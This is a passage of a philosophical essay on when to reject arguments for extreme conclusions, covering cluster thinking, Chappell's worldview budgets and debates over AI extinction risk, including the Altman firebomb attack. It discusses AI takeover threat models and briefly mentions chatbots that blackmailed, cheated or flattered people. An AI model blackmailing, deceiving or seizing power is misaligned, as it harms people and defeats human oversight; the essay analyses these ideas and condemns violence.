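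This has a drawback that McLaughlin doesn't discuss. If no further amount of well-being would make B better than A, scale no longer matters to that comparison. But scale could still matter fully when we compare two ways of producing well-being, such as two vaccination programmes, which is the comparison effective altruists most often need to make. They can therefore give up part of the second condition without becoming indifferent to numbers.

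### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

The limit could also come from how little we know. Holden Karnofsky took this approach in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, where he compared a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make space colonisation more likely.

In sequence thinking, a person builds a single model, makes a best guess about each quantity in it and accepts the answer. Karnofsky imagines someone comparing a vaccination charity with a space research charity. They estimate how many lives each saves per dollar, then reduce the estimates to allow for possible errors. They halve the vaccination estimate twice. They cut the space estimate by 95% for being speculative, then by 75%, 80% and 95% for doubts about the organisation, the opinions of experts and the record of similar charities. That leaves a quarter of the vaccination estimate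 and 1/8,000 of the space estimate. Space research still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccination estimate, and it easily could be if we count everyone who might one day live on other planets.

In cluster thinking, a person considers the choice from several perspectives, notes which option each one favours, and gives more weight to the more robust ones, meaning those that would probably hold up after further information and thought. A perspective that isn't robust has little influence, however large its numbers are. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. The person chooses the vaccination charity because the more robust perspectives favour it.

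Karnofsky limits the influence of any single model partly because one bad estimate can ruin the result. Robin Hanson defended cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, by listing ten conditions and giving each a probability of between 50% and 80%. At 80% each, the chance that they all hold is 11%. If one of them should have been given a probability of only 1 in 100,000, that chance would fall to about 1 in 750,000. People also tend to overlook conditions a plan depends on, so unusual plans usually look better than they are.

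We can't reliably fix this by reducing the final estimate, because we have to guess the reduction with the same fallible judgement. Karnofsky imagines a drunk person who has thought of a reason to jump from a great height. That person would be safer refusing to do anything so unusual than recalculating the benefits with a discount for drunkenness. Successful forecasters combine several models, and if one part of a forecasting system differs from the rest by a factor of ten billion, they suspect a coding error.

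Karnofsky still thinks the world needs more sequence thinking. It makes assumptions visible so that others can criticise them, and it produces ideas that nobody would reach by following conventional opinion. He once resisted the idea that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones, because it seemed to rest on a naive chain of logic, but later found that its supporters had researched it more thoroughly than he had realised. He therefore prefers sequence thinking for finding and discussing ideas, and cluster thinking for making the final decision.

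Cluster thinking is harder to criticise, since people often can't say how much weight they gave each perspective. Karnofsky also admits that a preference for normal behaviour can make people conform to terrible beliefs. But he doesn't treat the limit as fixed, so someone can try to persuade a cluster thinker by checking the uncertain estimates or looking for separate arguments for the same conclusion. By contrast, if the value of extra lives itself diminishes, no amount of research will restore it.

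Cluster thinking therefore gives us a reason not to press the button in real life, where we would doubt that it worked as described. It doesn't help us decide what would be right if we were certain about the odds.

### Epistemic learned helplessness

The blogger Scott Alexander goes further when an argument concerns a subject he knows little about. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different history of the ancient world. Velikovsky seemed obviously right to Alexander, then his critics did, and then the replies to the critics did.

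Alexander stopped being convinced after he read other unorthodox historians. They all seemed to have proved their theories, but the theories contradicted one another. For example, Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this field, and he now believes what archaeology professors say. If someone offers him a brilliant argument that they are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

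If false arguments convince us as often as true ones, finding an argument convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that it is true. Thomas Kelly gave a similar reason for rejecting arguments that look flawless, but Alexander's version depends more on who is reading. Suppose one unorthodox theory in a hundred is true, and every true theory convinces both an amateur and an expert. If half of the false theories also convince the amateur, a theory that convinces him has a 2% chance of being true. If one false theory in a hundred convinces the expert, a theory that convinces her has about a 50% chance of being true.

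This reasoning supports leaving a probability unchanged. Alexander goes too far when he says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" of being wrong, since a theory that had a 1% chance before he read the book still has a 1% chance afterwards. The difference between 1% and zero hardly matters for ancient history, but a 1% chance of a disaster can be worth acting on.

Alexander thinks most people are right to ignore arguments for weird conclusions, because otherwise any clever politician or swindler could talk them into anything. He speculates that some well-educated people became terrorists because they had never suffered for believing a bad argument. He also defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies until other researchers have confirmed them, since many such studies turn out to be wrong.

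The policy makes it harder to discover that something everyone believes is false. Alexander acknowledges this, and is glad that a few people never adopt the policy. What sounds weird also depends on where we grew up. In some circles, for example, it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work.

Trusting experts can also conflict with distrusting clever arguments. A law student who commented on the essay had studied the history of compulsory sterilisation in the United States and found that its supporters had very convincing legal and scientific arguments. When the Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*, only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. Someone who ignored clever arguments for drastic measures might have sided with Butler, while someone who trusted respected authorities would probably have sided with the majority.

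### Free inquiry and constrained action

In *The train to crazy town*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2026) wants people to follow arguments to extreme conclusions and decide separately whether to act on them. In his classes on charity and eating meat, he finds that students reason badly because they feel they must defend how they live. He would rather they said that they don't do as much as they should, and that doing more is on their "moral to-do list".

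This probably makes it easier to admit an uncomfortable truth, but it can also become an excuse. A slave owner could have agreed with every argument for abolition and freed nobody. Chappell answers that people should prioritize the items on their list and start with improvements that do a lot of good for little personal sacrifice.

He also wants to stop one worldview from taking over all our decisions. He suggests dividing resources among worldviews roughly in proportion to how credible they are, as if each had its own agent with its own budget. Suppose someone has $1,000 to give and these opinions:

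| Worldview | Credibility | Value of $1 if the worldview is right | Expected value of $1 | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help people alive today | 60% | 1 | 0.6 | $600 |
| Help animals | 30% | 10 | 3 | $300 |
| Protect the far future | 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | $100 |

A person who maximised expected value would give the whole $1,000 to the far future, at least until extra money started to do much less good there. For someone with separate budgets, raising the 10,000 to 10 million changes nothing. They also don't need a single ranking of all their options, so they avoid McLaughlin's problem by giving up his first condition. Chappell admits that the split is somewhat arbitrary and that the result isn't ideal according to any of the worldviews.

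A budget doesn't stop an agent from doing something terrible with its share, so Chappell adds common-sense constraints on action. He welcomes speculative arguments that alert us to disasters we might have neglected. He thinks arguments for theft, assassination or gambling with the world's existence should be discussed in philosophy classes but not acted on. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he would accept a gamble like the one with the button, and later went to prison for fraud involving his customers' money.

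Chappell defends these constraints by pointing to their consequences. People who conclude that they should break an important moral rule for the greater good are usually wrong, and they can't tell from the inside whether they are an exception. Suppose they are right one time in ten. If breaking the rule does 100 units of good when they are right and 50 units of harm when they are wrong, it does 35 units of harm on average. If it does 1,000 units of good when they are right, it does 55 units of good on average. Very high stakes could therefore still justify breaking the rule, unless people who think the stakes are very high are also more likely to be wrong, or do more harm when they are wrong.

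Both are plausible, since someone who believes that everything is at stake has a strong motive to overlook mistakes and may use more extreme methods. Chappell also suggests asking whether common sense would recognise the case as an exception, as it does when someone lies to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. Common sense often contains information we can't put into words, and it affects how other people react to what we do. But an abolitionist who broke the law to help slaves escape would have failed this test in a place where most people approved of slavery.

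### A judgement about truth or about risk

People who hesitate to accept or act on an extreme conclusion may doubt that it is true, or they may fear the consequences of acting on it if it is false. Alexander's policy is mainly about truth, because he doesn't think a convincing argument gives him any reason to change his mind. Karnofsky says he aims for better decisions rather than correct beliefs, but some of his advice can also be defended as a way of estimating the truth.

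Suppose we think charities do about 1 unit of good per dollar, and that most are within 1 unit of this. A careful study estimates that one charity does 3, with a typical error of 1. A speculative calculation estimates that another does 1,000, with a typical error of 1,000. If our expectations about charities and the errors in the estimates both follow bell curves, we should average each estimate with our original expectation, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. We should then expect the first charity to do 2 units of good per dollar and the second only 1.001. This result doesn't depend on aversion to risk, but it does assume that a charity a thousand times better than average is almost impossible, which a supporter of space research would dispute.

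Chappell, in *All of Richard Y Chappell's Comments + Replies*, takes a similar approach to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward if you hand over your wallet. He is inclined to treat the size of the reward as a sign that the promise is correspondingly unlikely to be true. If the stranger promises ten times as much and you think the promise ten times less likely to be true, the offer is no more attractive than before. This works because you can decide how far to believe the stranger, so it doesn't help with the devil's tickets described earlier, where the story fixes the tiny probability.

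Chappell's constraints on theft and violence are mostly about risk, but they also depend on a claim about truth. A person can keep believing that some theft would do more good than harm while denying that they can recognise such a theft.

You can sometimes find out why you aren't acting on a conclusion by imagining that the action is cheap and easy to undo. If you would give $10 to space research but not your savings, you are probably worried about the risk of being wrong. If you wouldn't give even $10, you probably don't believe the argument, and the next question is whether you have a reason to think it false or it just sounds strange to you.

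Holding back also has risks. If you give to vaccination and your friend's argument was right, you have passed up the chance to do far more good. If you give to space research and the argument was wrong, children may die for lack of a vaccine. A person who appeals to risk has to compare both of these possible mistakes.

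## Rejecting AI risk because it sounds absurd

Many people who hear that artificial intelligence might kill everyone don't look for a false premise, because the conclusion already sounds too absurd to take seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended an extreme version of it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book they published in September 2025. Their subject is superintelligent AI, which would far surpass people at almost every intellectual task. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists the three premises that the book defends explicitly, and the title follows from them:

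1. A superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to.
2. Such an AI would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect.
3. All existing plans to prevent this will fail.
4. So if anyone builds a superintelligent AI, everyone will die.

According to *IABIED Book Review*, the book makes this claim about AI built with "anything remotely like current techniques". A more modest argument would replace "almost surely" with "quite possibly" and conclude that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Finding the book's near-certainty absurd is not by itself a reason to reject the modest conclusion.

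The absurdity heuristic is the habit of treating a claim as false because it sounds bizarre. It usually works. If someone tells us that an egg unscrambled itself, we are right to dismiss the story without checking the details.

### The case for trusting the reaction

Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" in an essay for a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He argued that AI is computer code, so it has no goals and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. He also said that important new technologies have always caused moral panics, that nobody has said what would falsify the prediction, and that the believers resemble an apocalypse cult.

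The toaster comparison is a weak objection to premise 2. A chess program isn't alive, but it chooses moves that lead to checkmate, and premise 2 requires only this kind of wanting. The remark about cults may be a reason to distrust what the believers report, but it doesn't show that any of their premises is false.

*Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* defends the reaction more carefully. Human consumption has grown for about 12,000 years despite many disasters, and extinction would end that trend. Clever theories often fail in unexpected ways. Dramatic ideas spread whether or not they are true. People who warn about AI may gain donations and status if we believe them.

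We should trust a prediction less if it would make a good film, because people repeat good stories whether or not they are right. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 predictions are right, and that a tenth of the right ones and a tenth of the wrong ones make good stories. We hear all 100 good stories. We also hear the other 90 right predictions, but only 81 of the 810 dull wrong ones, because few people repeat them. Of the predictions we hear, 10% of the good stories are right, compared with 53% of the rest. But the good stories are still right as often as predictions in general, so this effect only cancels the credit we might have given an idea for being widely known.

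The record of failed predictions is harder to interpret. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, mentions Thomas Malthus's predictions about population, the Y2K computer bug, and Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Yudkowsky and Soares list dangers that people wrongly played down, such as leaded petrol and Chernobyl. Neither list shows how often warnings come true. Y2K is also an awkward example of a false alarm, since programmers spent years fixing the software.

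The record of extinction predictions is bound to look reassuring, because anyone able to check it will find that every prediction has failed. The record may also be short. *On AI Doom* looks for earlier generations who had serious scientific reasons to fear human extinction, and finds none before nuclear weapons.

People who find AI risk absurd can also appeal to the rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. How much evidence a claim needs depends on what we are using the claim for. Suppose we initially give a new technology a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. Raising that probability to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000, but raising it to 1% takes a ratio of only about 100. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, argues that when the stakes are this high, people who want to dismiss a risk must meet the higher standard of proof.

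The starting figure is also in dispute. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander points out that none of about a hundred major inventions has killed everyone, which suggests a figure near zero. But he also counts about a dozen times that a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one, which suggests a figure near 100%. Both comparisons are loose, because none of the inventions could outthink its inventors, and the human species evolved rather than being designed.

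Alexander was answering Tyler Cowen's argument that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fire, and nobody can foresee those of AI. Cowen concluded that we should go ahead with AI and not be very impressed by arguments that it will cause extinction. Alexander replied that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching, we would have no idea what was about to happen, but we wouldn't conclude that we were safe. Cowen's point counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of extinction, but it doesn't support a probability close to zero, which would also require a confident forecast.

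### Does absurdity predict the future badly?

Yudkowsky, in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, claims that people who dismissed predictions as absurd over the last few centuries would have done better to say "I don't know". He describes three situations in which the heuristic fails:

- We know the underlying laws. A helium balloon seems to break the rule that things fall, but anyone who can calculate the forces on it should expect it to rise.
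- We have abstract evidence and ignore it because the conclusion sounds wrong.
- The familiar pattern doesn't last. Yudkowsky thinks that over fifty years the future usually breaks the rules that seemed obvious at the start.

His historical example is Lee de Forest, whose accusers in 1913 said he had misled investors with the "absurd" claim that people would soon be able to send the human voice across the Atlantic.

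De Forest's case makes a good story because he was right about radio. A commenter on the essay objected that absurd-sounding predictions that came true are a "highly self-selected sample". We also need to count the ones that failed, most of which are forgotten. Suppose 80% of the true predictions made in 1900 sounded absurd at the time, and 95% of the false ones did. Yudkowsky would then be right that the future usually sounds absurd, but sounding absurd would still be slight evidence against a prediction, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

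We can also calculate when "I don't know" would score better than dismissing predictions that sound absurd. A standard way to score forecasts is to add up the logarithms of the probabilities a person gave to what actually happened. On yes-or-no questions, "I don't know" means giving each answer 50%. Someone who gives every absurd-sounding prediction a 1% chance does worse than this only if more than about 15% of them come true. Someone who gives them one chance in a million does worse if more than about 5% do. Nobody has a representative list of absurd predictions from which to find the real rate, so Yudkowsky's claim is unproven. It is most plausible as a criticism of people who treat "absurd" as if it meant "impossible".

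Yudkowsky adds that, as far as anyone knows, nothing that happened in the twentieth century broke the law of conservation of energy. So it is safer to reject a prediction because it breaks a well-tested law than because it sounds strange. Human extinction from AI would not break such a law, but neither would most predictions that turn out to be false.

### Every argument has to stop somewhere

Alexander had made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as long as Ireland, and a reader asked whether he was relying on the absurdity heuristic. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Alexander replies that everybody relies on it eventually. If he calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget, he would be assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. If he checked that by studying their construction projects, he would be assuming that they have no secret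 technology. At some point he has to stop checking his assumptions and say that the alternative is absurd.

Alexander thinks that when talking to other people, we can stop at the first claim they also find absurd. Nearly all his readers agreed that Neom was absurd, but people disagree about AI risk, so a critic who only calls the conclusion absurd has stopped too early. Alexander suggests that someone thinking alone record predictions and check the results. If things you give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, you are dismissing too much.

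Alexander also recommends asking why an idea came to your attention. You can dismiss the idea that a random number below a million will be 282,058, because nothing singled that number out. But somebody did propose Neom, so to dismiss it he has to explain why they did. He blames the king's megalomania and his advisers' fear. Similarly, a person who dismisses AI risk has to explain why some leading AI scientists worry about it. Alexander admits that such explanations are easy to invent and that he usually dislikes them.

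Karnofsky argues in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* that no view of the long-term future sounds sensible. He thinks this century's technology could let our descendants, or machines, spread through the galaxy. That would place us at the very start of a process lasting billions of years, which sounded so grandiose that he was sceptical for years. But even if the expansion takes 100,000 years, we still live in a tiny and very unusual part of the galaxy's history. A sceptic who is sure it will never happen has to be very confident about the limits of technology, the choices of future people, or human extinction.

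Karnofsky's argument, like Schwitzgebel's about theories of mind, makes strangeness a weaker reason to prefer one view to another. But he gives the sceptical possibilities a combined probability of more than 50%. On his figures, it is wild to be nearly certain that expansion won't happen, but not to think that it probably won't. His argument is also about settling the galaxy, so someone could accept all of it and still think that AI will remain under human control.

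### What could have trained this intuition?

A fire commander's sense of danger comes from many fires, and a grandmaster's judgement from thousands of games, but nobody has seen what happens after a society builds machines more capable than itself. Our expectations about machines come from films about robots and from machines that people can switch off. Extinction by AI would probably sound absurd to people with this experience even if it were a real danger, so the fact that it sounds absurd is weak evidence against it.

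The same test weakens the argument for extinction wherever it relies on intuition. Yudkowsky and Soares support premise 2 with stories about imaginary AIs and a comparison to evolution, which shaped people to have children but left them with other desires. If premise 2 seems true to a reader mainly because the stories are vivid, that reader is also relying on an untrained intuition.

A version of the reversal test also helps here. People who find it absurd that we could lose control of superintelligent machines can ask whether it sounds normal that we would keep control of them forever. If somebody builds such machines, one or the other will happen. A person who finds both absurd can't use absurdity to choose between them.

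Both sides can offer debunking explanations of the other's beliefs. Shariatmadari says we have every incentive to disbelieve the book, and an investor in AI has more incentive than most. Someone who has spent a career warning about AI has reasons to keep believing in the danger. These explanations are a good reason to check the premises ourselves, but we can't learn from them which side is right.

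### What the forecasting record shows

We can check forecasts of what AI will be able to do in time to learn from them, unlike forecasts of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, as the institute reported later that year. In 2026, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

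Other forecasters have expected too much too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Yudkowsky's deadline for nanotechnology passed without a disaster.

Forecasts that are still open have also moved in both directions, and they can't yet be counted as successes or failures. By July 2026 the medians on the public forecasting site Metaculus had moved later, to August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its experts' median as 2050 for a more demanding definition, assuming such AI arrives before 2100.

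The forecasters' errors about the Olympiad are a good reason not to dismiss a capability because it sounds far-fetched. They bear on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI, and somewhat on premise 1. They are weak evidence about premise 2, because a system can win a mathematics medal regardless of what it would do with more power. Simon's error shows that even an expert can predict a capability decades too early, but a delay doesn't remove the danger.

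### Multiplying down to 2.6%

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book in 2025 and estimated the risk in stages. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, checked the meaning of each stage with him before replying. The table shows the blogger's probability that each stage prevents a catastrophe if the earlier ones haven't.

| What might prevent a catastrophe | Probability | Remaining risk |
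|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes it safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better safety methods make it safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| People see it do something alarming and shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| It still can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The blogger didn't find this reassuring. He thinks people are much more likely to be killed by a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals that conflict with ours, than in a car accident. He objects to the book's near-certainty because its argument has several doubtful steps.

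Harms calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, a name Yudkowsky gave it ten years earlier. People who break an event into stages tend to forget how much each stage should change their view of the next, overlook other routes to the same result, and choose moderate probabilities, which become tiny when multiplied. Harms shows that the method can also produce alarming results. Someone could give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence each year, just because that sounds modest, and conclude that it has only a 37% chance of surviving the next hundred years.

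The blogger anticipated part of this. He said that his probabilities already assumed the earlier stages had failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying when they should. He is right that the method is valid. But if ordinary training has failed, the problem is probably harder than he expected, so better methods are less likely to work. Lowering their chance of success from 70% to 40% doubles the final risk to 5.2%. With 5%, 50%, 50%, 40% and 10% in the table, the final risk would be 13%.

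Harms also lists dangers that the stages leave out, such as humans gradually losing influence or people using an obedient AI to kill. The blogger had estimated the risk from misuse separately, at 8%.

Doubt about the whole model matters more than doubt about any single stage. If the blogger gave a 20% weight to a view on which the risk is 50%, his own estimate would rise from 2.6% to about 12%. Someone who starts at 95% and gives the blogger's view the same weight would fall only to about 77%. Harms doesn't think readers should become as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares after one short book. He says the book argues that everyone will die, which is different from arguing that its readers now have enough evidence to be sure.

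Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) are harsher in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, where they argue that the book offers no meaningful empirical evidence and that its method is "more theology than science". They think a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives should make testable predictions about weaker systems, though they don't demand an example of a murderous superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares had pointed to chatbots that blackmailed, cheated or flattered people. Barnett and his co-authors reply that such behaviour is recognisably human, whereas the book predicts alien motives.

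The word "theology" appeals to the same sense of absurdity as Andreessen's remark about cults, but the demand for testable predictions is fair. A lack of them is a reason to be less confident in the theory, but not to be confident that AI is safe. A commenter answered that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. Another pointed out that a superintelligent being wouldn't need alien motives to be disastrous, since ordinary human selfishness could be enough.

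Barnett and his co-authors also dispute particular premises. Evolution could shape our brains only through our genes, but training directly adjusts the connections that produce an AI's behaviour. They therefore think trainers can predict and control an AI's motives much better than evolution controlled ours. They also expect AI to become powerful gradually, giving people time to notice and correct problems. A reader can assess both claims without considering how absurd extinction sounds.

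### Müller and Cannon's objection

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from AI. They traced about two-thirds of the basic disagreements to forecasts or claims about causes, and only 11% to values. This suggests that even people who dismiss the risk often have a premise they could dispute, though the sample consists of guests on a single podcast and language models did the classifying.

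*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) complains that few academics have developed such objections rigorously, and names Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine an older argument:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
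3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which implies that a superintelligent machine could care only about making paperclips. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but think that "intelligence" changes meaning between them. In the first it means general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes stepping back from a task to ask whether it is worth doing. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. If the word has two meanings, the conclusion doesn't follow.

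They argue that using one meaning throughout makes one of the premises doubtful. If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both, the second premise is doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, and a superintelligent AI should be able to as well. If it means instrumental intelligence in both, the first premise is doubtful, because a program that is superhuman only at Go can't consider anything outside the game and so threatens nobody.

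Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. According to the argument for existential risk, the program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it couldn't work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why its reasoning would stop there.

A defender can answer that it needn't stop. The program might understand that people value other things more than Go, and still choose its actions by whether they help it win. It would then be general enough to be dangerous without adopting our goals. Müller and Cannon consider a similar reply, in which an AI has moral insight but no motivation to act on it. They say this adds a premise that needs its own defence, and that anyone who adds it no longer needs the orthogonality thesis.

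Müller and Cannon are right that the argument as they state it has a gap, but filling it doesn't require the orthogonality thesis. It requires only that *some* superintelligent AI might reflect on its goals and keep a dangerous one. People sometimes improve their goals by reflecting on them, but intelligent people have also reflected on theirs and still defended slavery. So the objection weakens the claim that extinction is nearly certain more than the claim that it is a serious risk. Müller and Cannon acknowledge that they may be wrong, and they think the risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

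Their objection would be just as good if the conclusion sounded ordinary. They identify a particular step in the argument, so a defender knows what to repair and a critic can say whether the repair works. Someone who only finds the conclusion absurd may be right that a premise is false, but gives others no way to find out which one.

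## AI risk arguments that seem to justify unacceptable actions

Some people reject the claim that AI could kill everyone because they think it would justify attacking the people who build AI, which is plainly wrong. Someone using the absurdity heuristic, by contrast, objects to how the claim sounds. Three philosophers have derived another unwelcome conclusion, that people who fear a catastrophe from AI should not try to make AI safer.

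### The argument from violence

According to the authorities, a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman on 10 April 2026. KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt. The 20-year-old suspect pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). Court filings say that he had written about AI and "impending extinction". His lawyer said that the suspect was having a mental health crisis and did not want to harm anyone. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

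Groups that warn about AI condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home. The Future of Life Institute's CEO called it "utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). PauseAI said the suspect had no role in the group but had posted about 34 messages on its forum, none of them an explicit call to violence, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

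Some critics replied that anyone who really expected extinction would support such attacks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, collected their posts. Many of them rely on this argument or a variation on it:

1. If AI threatened to kill everyone, violence against its developers would be justified.
2. Violence against them is not justified.
3. So AI does not threaten to kill everyone.

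In one variation, critics infer from the condemnations that people who warn about extinction don't believe their own warnings. But AI could be dangerous even if all of them were lying.

### Why the moral premise takes the blame

A critic might argue that AI does not threaten everyone, because such a threat would justify violence against AI developers, and that violence is wrong. But if the violence is wrong, the mistake could instead be the premise that the threat would justify it. We can test the argument by asking the critic whether attacking developers would still be wrong if AI did threaten everyone. If they say yes, they have rejected that premise. If they say no, they are sure that violence is wrong only because they already believe that AI is not such a threat, so they can't use its wrongness to prove that belief.

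The critic may have no answer and just be certain that violence is wrong as things stand. If they also accept premise 1, then to be consistent they must conclude that AI isn't a threat. But their certainty is evidence about AI only if they would have been less certain had AI been more dangerous. Most people who condemn a firebombing have never studied AI and would condemn it whether or not AI was dangerous. Their judgement is therefore almost no evidence about whether AI is a threat, since its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

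Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate programme about AI risk, puts the chance of an irreversible AI catastrophe by 2050 at around 50%. Yet in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, he says that there was no excuse for the attack. Public statements are imperfect evidence of what people think, but his fits the view that the judgement against violence doesn't depend on doubting the danger.

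Rejecting claims about AI risk because they seem to justify violence would also prove too much. Mowshowitz notes that some supporters of faster AI development have called for violence against its opponents, on the grounds that AI could cure diseases and anyone who delays it is a murderer. By the same reasoning, the claim that AI could cure diseases would be false. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives a historical example. In 1945 people feared that if every country acquired nuclear weapons, someone would eventually use them. They didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove that they meant it, and their restraint was no evidence that nuclear war was harmless.

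### Suspicion of ideas that incite drastic acts

The argument from violence has a more sensible idea behind it. Someone who wants followers to break ordinary moral rules can tell them there is an emergency, so we should be wary of claims that seem to call for drastic action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of false alarms attract people who want to use violence, but only 10% of real ones do. If we initially thought an alarm had a 20% chance of being real, learning that it had attracted such people would lower that chance to about 11%.

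If a claim about AI risk attracts violent people, that is a reason to check the evidence for it more carefully, but strong evidence about AI itself could easily outweigh this concern. We would also need to know that violent people are drawn to false alarms more than to real ones, since a real emergency might attract them just as much.

Others conclude that people should stop saying that AI could end humanity, because someone unstable might act on it. That is an argument about what people should say, and it doesn't affect whether the claim is true. A doctor may have to break bad news gently to a patient who could do something desperate, but that doesn't make the diagnosis less accurate. Mowshowitz asks people to stop calling developers "murderers", even if they think the word is accurate, but he defends their right to say that building superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

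### "It wouldn't work" and "it would be wrong anyway"

A threat to everyone doesn't by itself justify violence. Premise 1 is true only if violence would also reduce the threat, no peaceful method would do better, and moral rules against violence can be overridden when enough is at stake.

Yudkowsky denies that unlawful violence could prevent extinction. He argues that if one researcher, executive or company stopped working on AI, others would take over, and that stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity. He thinks that only a ban enforced everywhere could help, and that violence makes such a ban harder to achieve because movements that use it lose public sympathy.

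Yudkowsky compares this to asking how sure a parent must be that their child has terminal cancer before they start killing puppies. It doesn't matter how sure they are, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. A commenter objected that puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas an AI executive has some influence on AI. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's main argument, which is that the industry would easily replace people who have influence.

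The evidence on public sympathy is mixed. Another commenter cited a meta-analysis of experiments in which people read news stories about protests. Stories about peaceful protests raised support for the cause by 0.25 standard deviations, while stories about violent ones had no clear effect (−0.04). These results favour peaceful protest, but they don't show that violence reduces support, and the experiments measured approval, not political success.

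An act that might prevent extinction might also make it more likely. Critics sometimes overlook this when they say that if extinction is nearly certain, anything with a chance of preventing it must be worth trying. An act with a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point and a 10% chance of raising it by one point raises the risk on average, and it is worse the more there is to lose.

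Many people find this kind of answer disturbing because it sounds as if the speaker would approve of violence that worked. When critics raised this with Yudkowsky, he denied having said that and pointed them to the essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. Mowshowitz says outright that violence would be immoral even if it were effective. He thinks people discuss whether it works because that point is less obvious, and he considers it unfair to treat their silence about morality as approval.

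Mowshowitz is right that silence isn't approval, but the critics have noticed a weakness. If the only thing wrong with violence were that it fails, a person who wrongly expected it to succeed would see no reason to hold back, whereas a moral rule that holds whatever the stakes would give them a reason. Someone who doubts that any rule is absolute can still accept Chappell's point that people who think they have found an exception are usually mistaken. Premise 1 is false if violence wouldn't work or if it would be wrong even if it did, so defenders of the argument have to answer both objections.

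### Force under a treaty

Critics also quote Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, in which he called for an international ban on training the most powerful AI systems and said that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue data center by airstrike". They say this shows he already agrees that the danger justifies violence.

He answers that people can learn what a law requires and avoid its penalties by obeying it, whereas they can't predict or avoid attacks by individuals. Most people accept that the police may use force but don't accept that anyone else may punish suspected criminals. Shapira similarly says that proposing a treaty isn't a call for violence just because the treaty includes penalties for breaking it.

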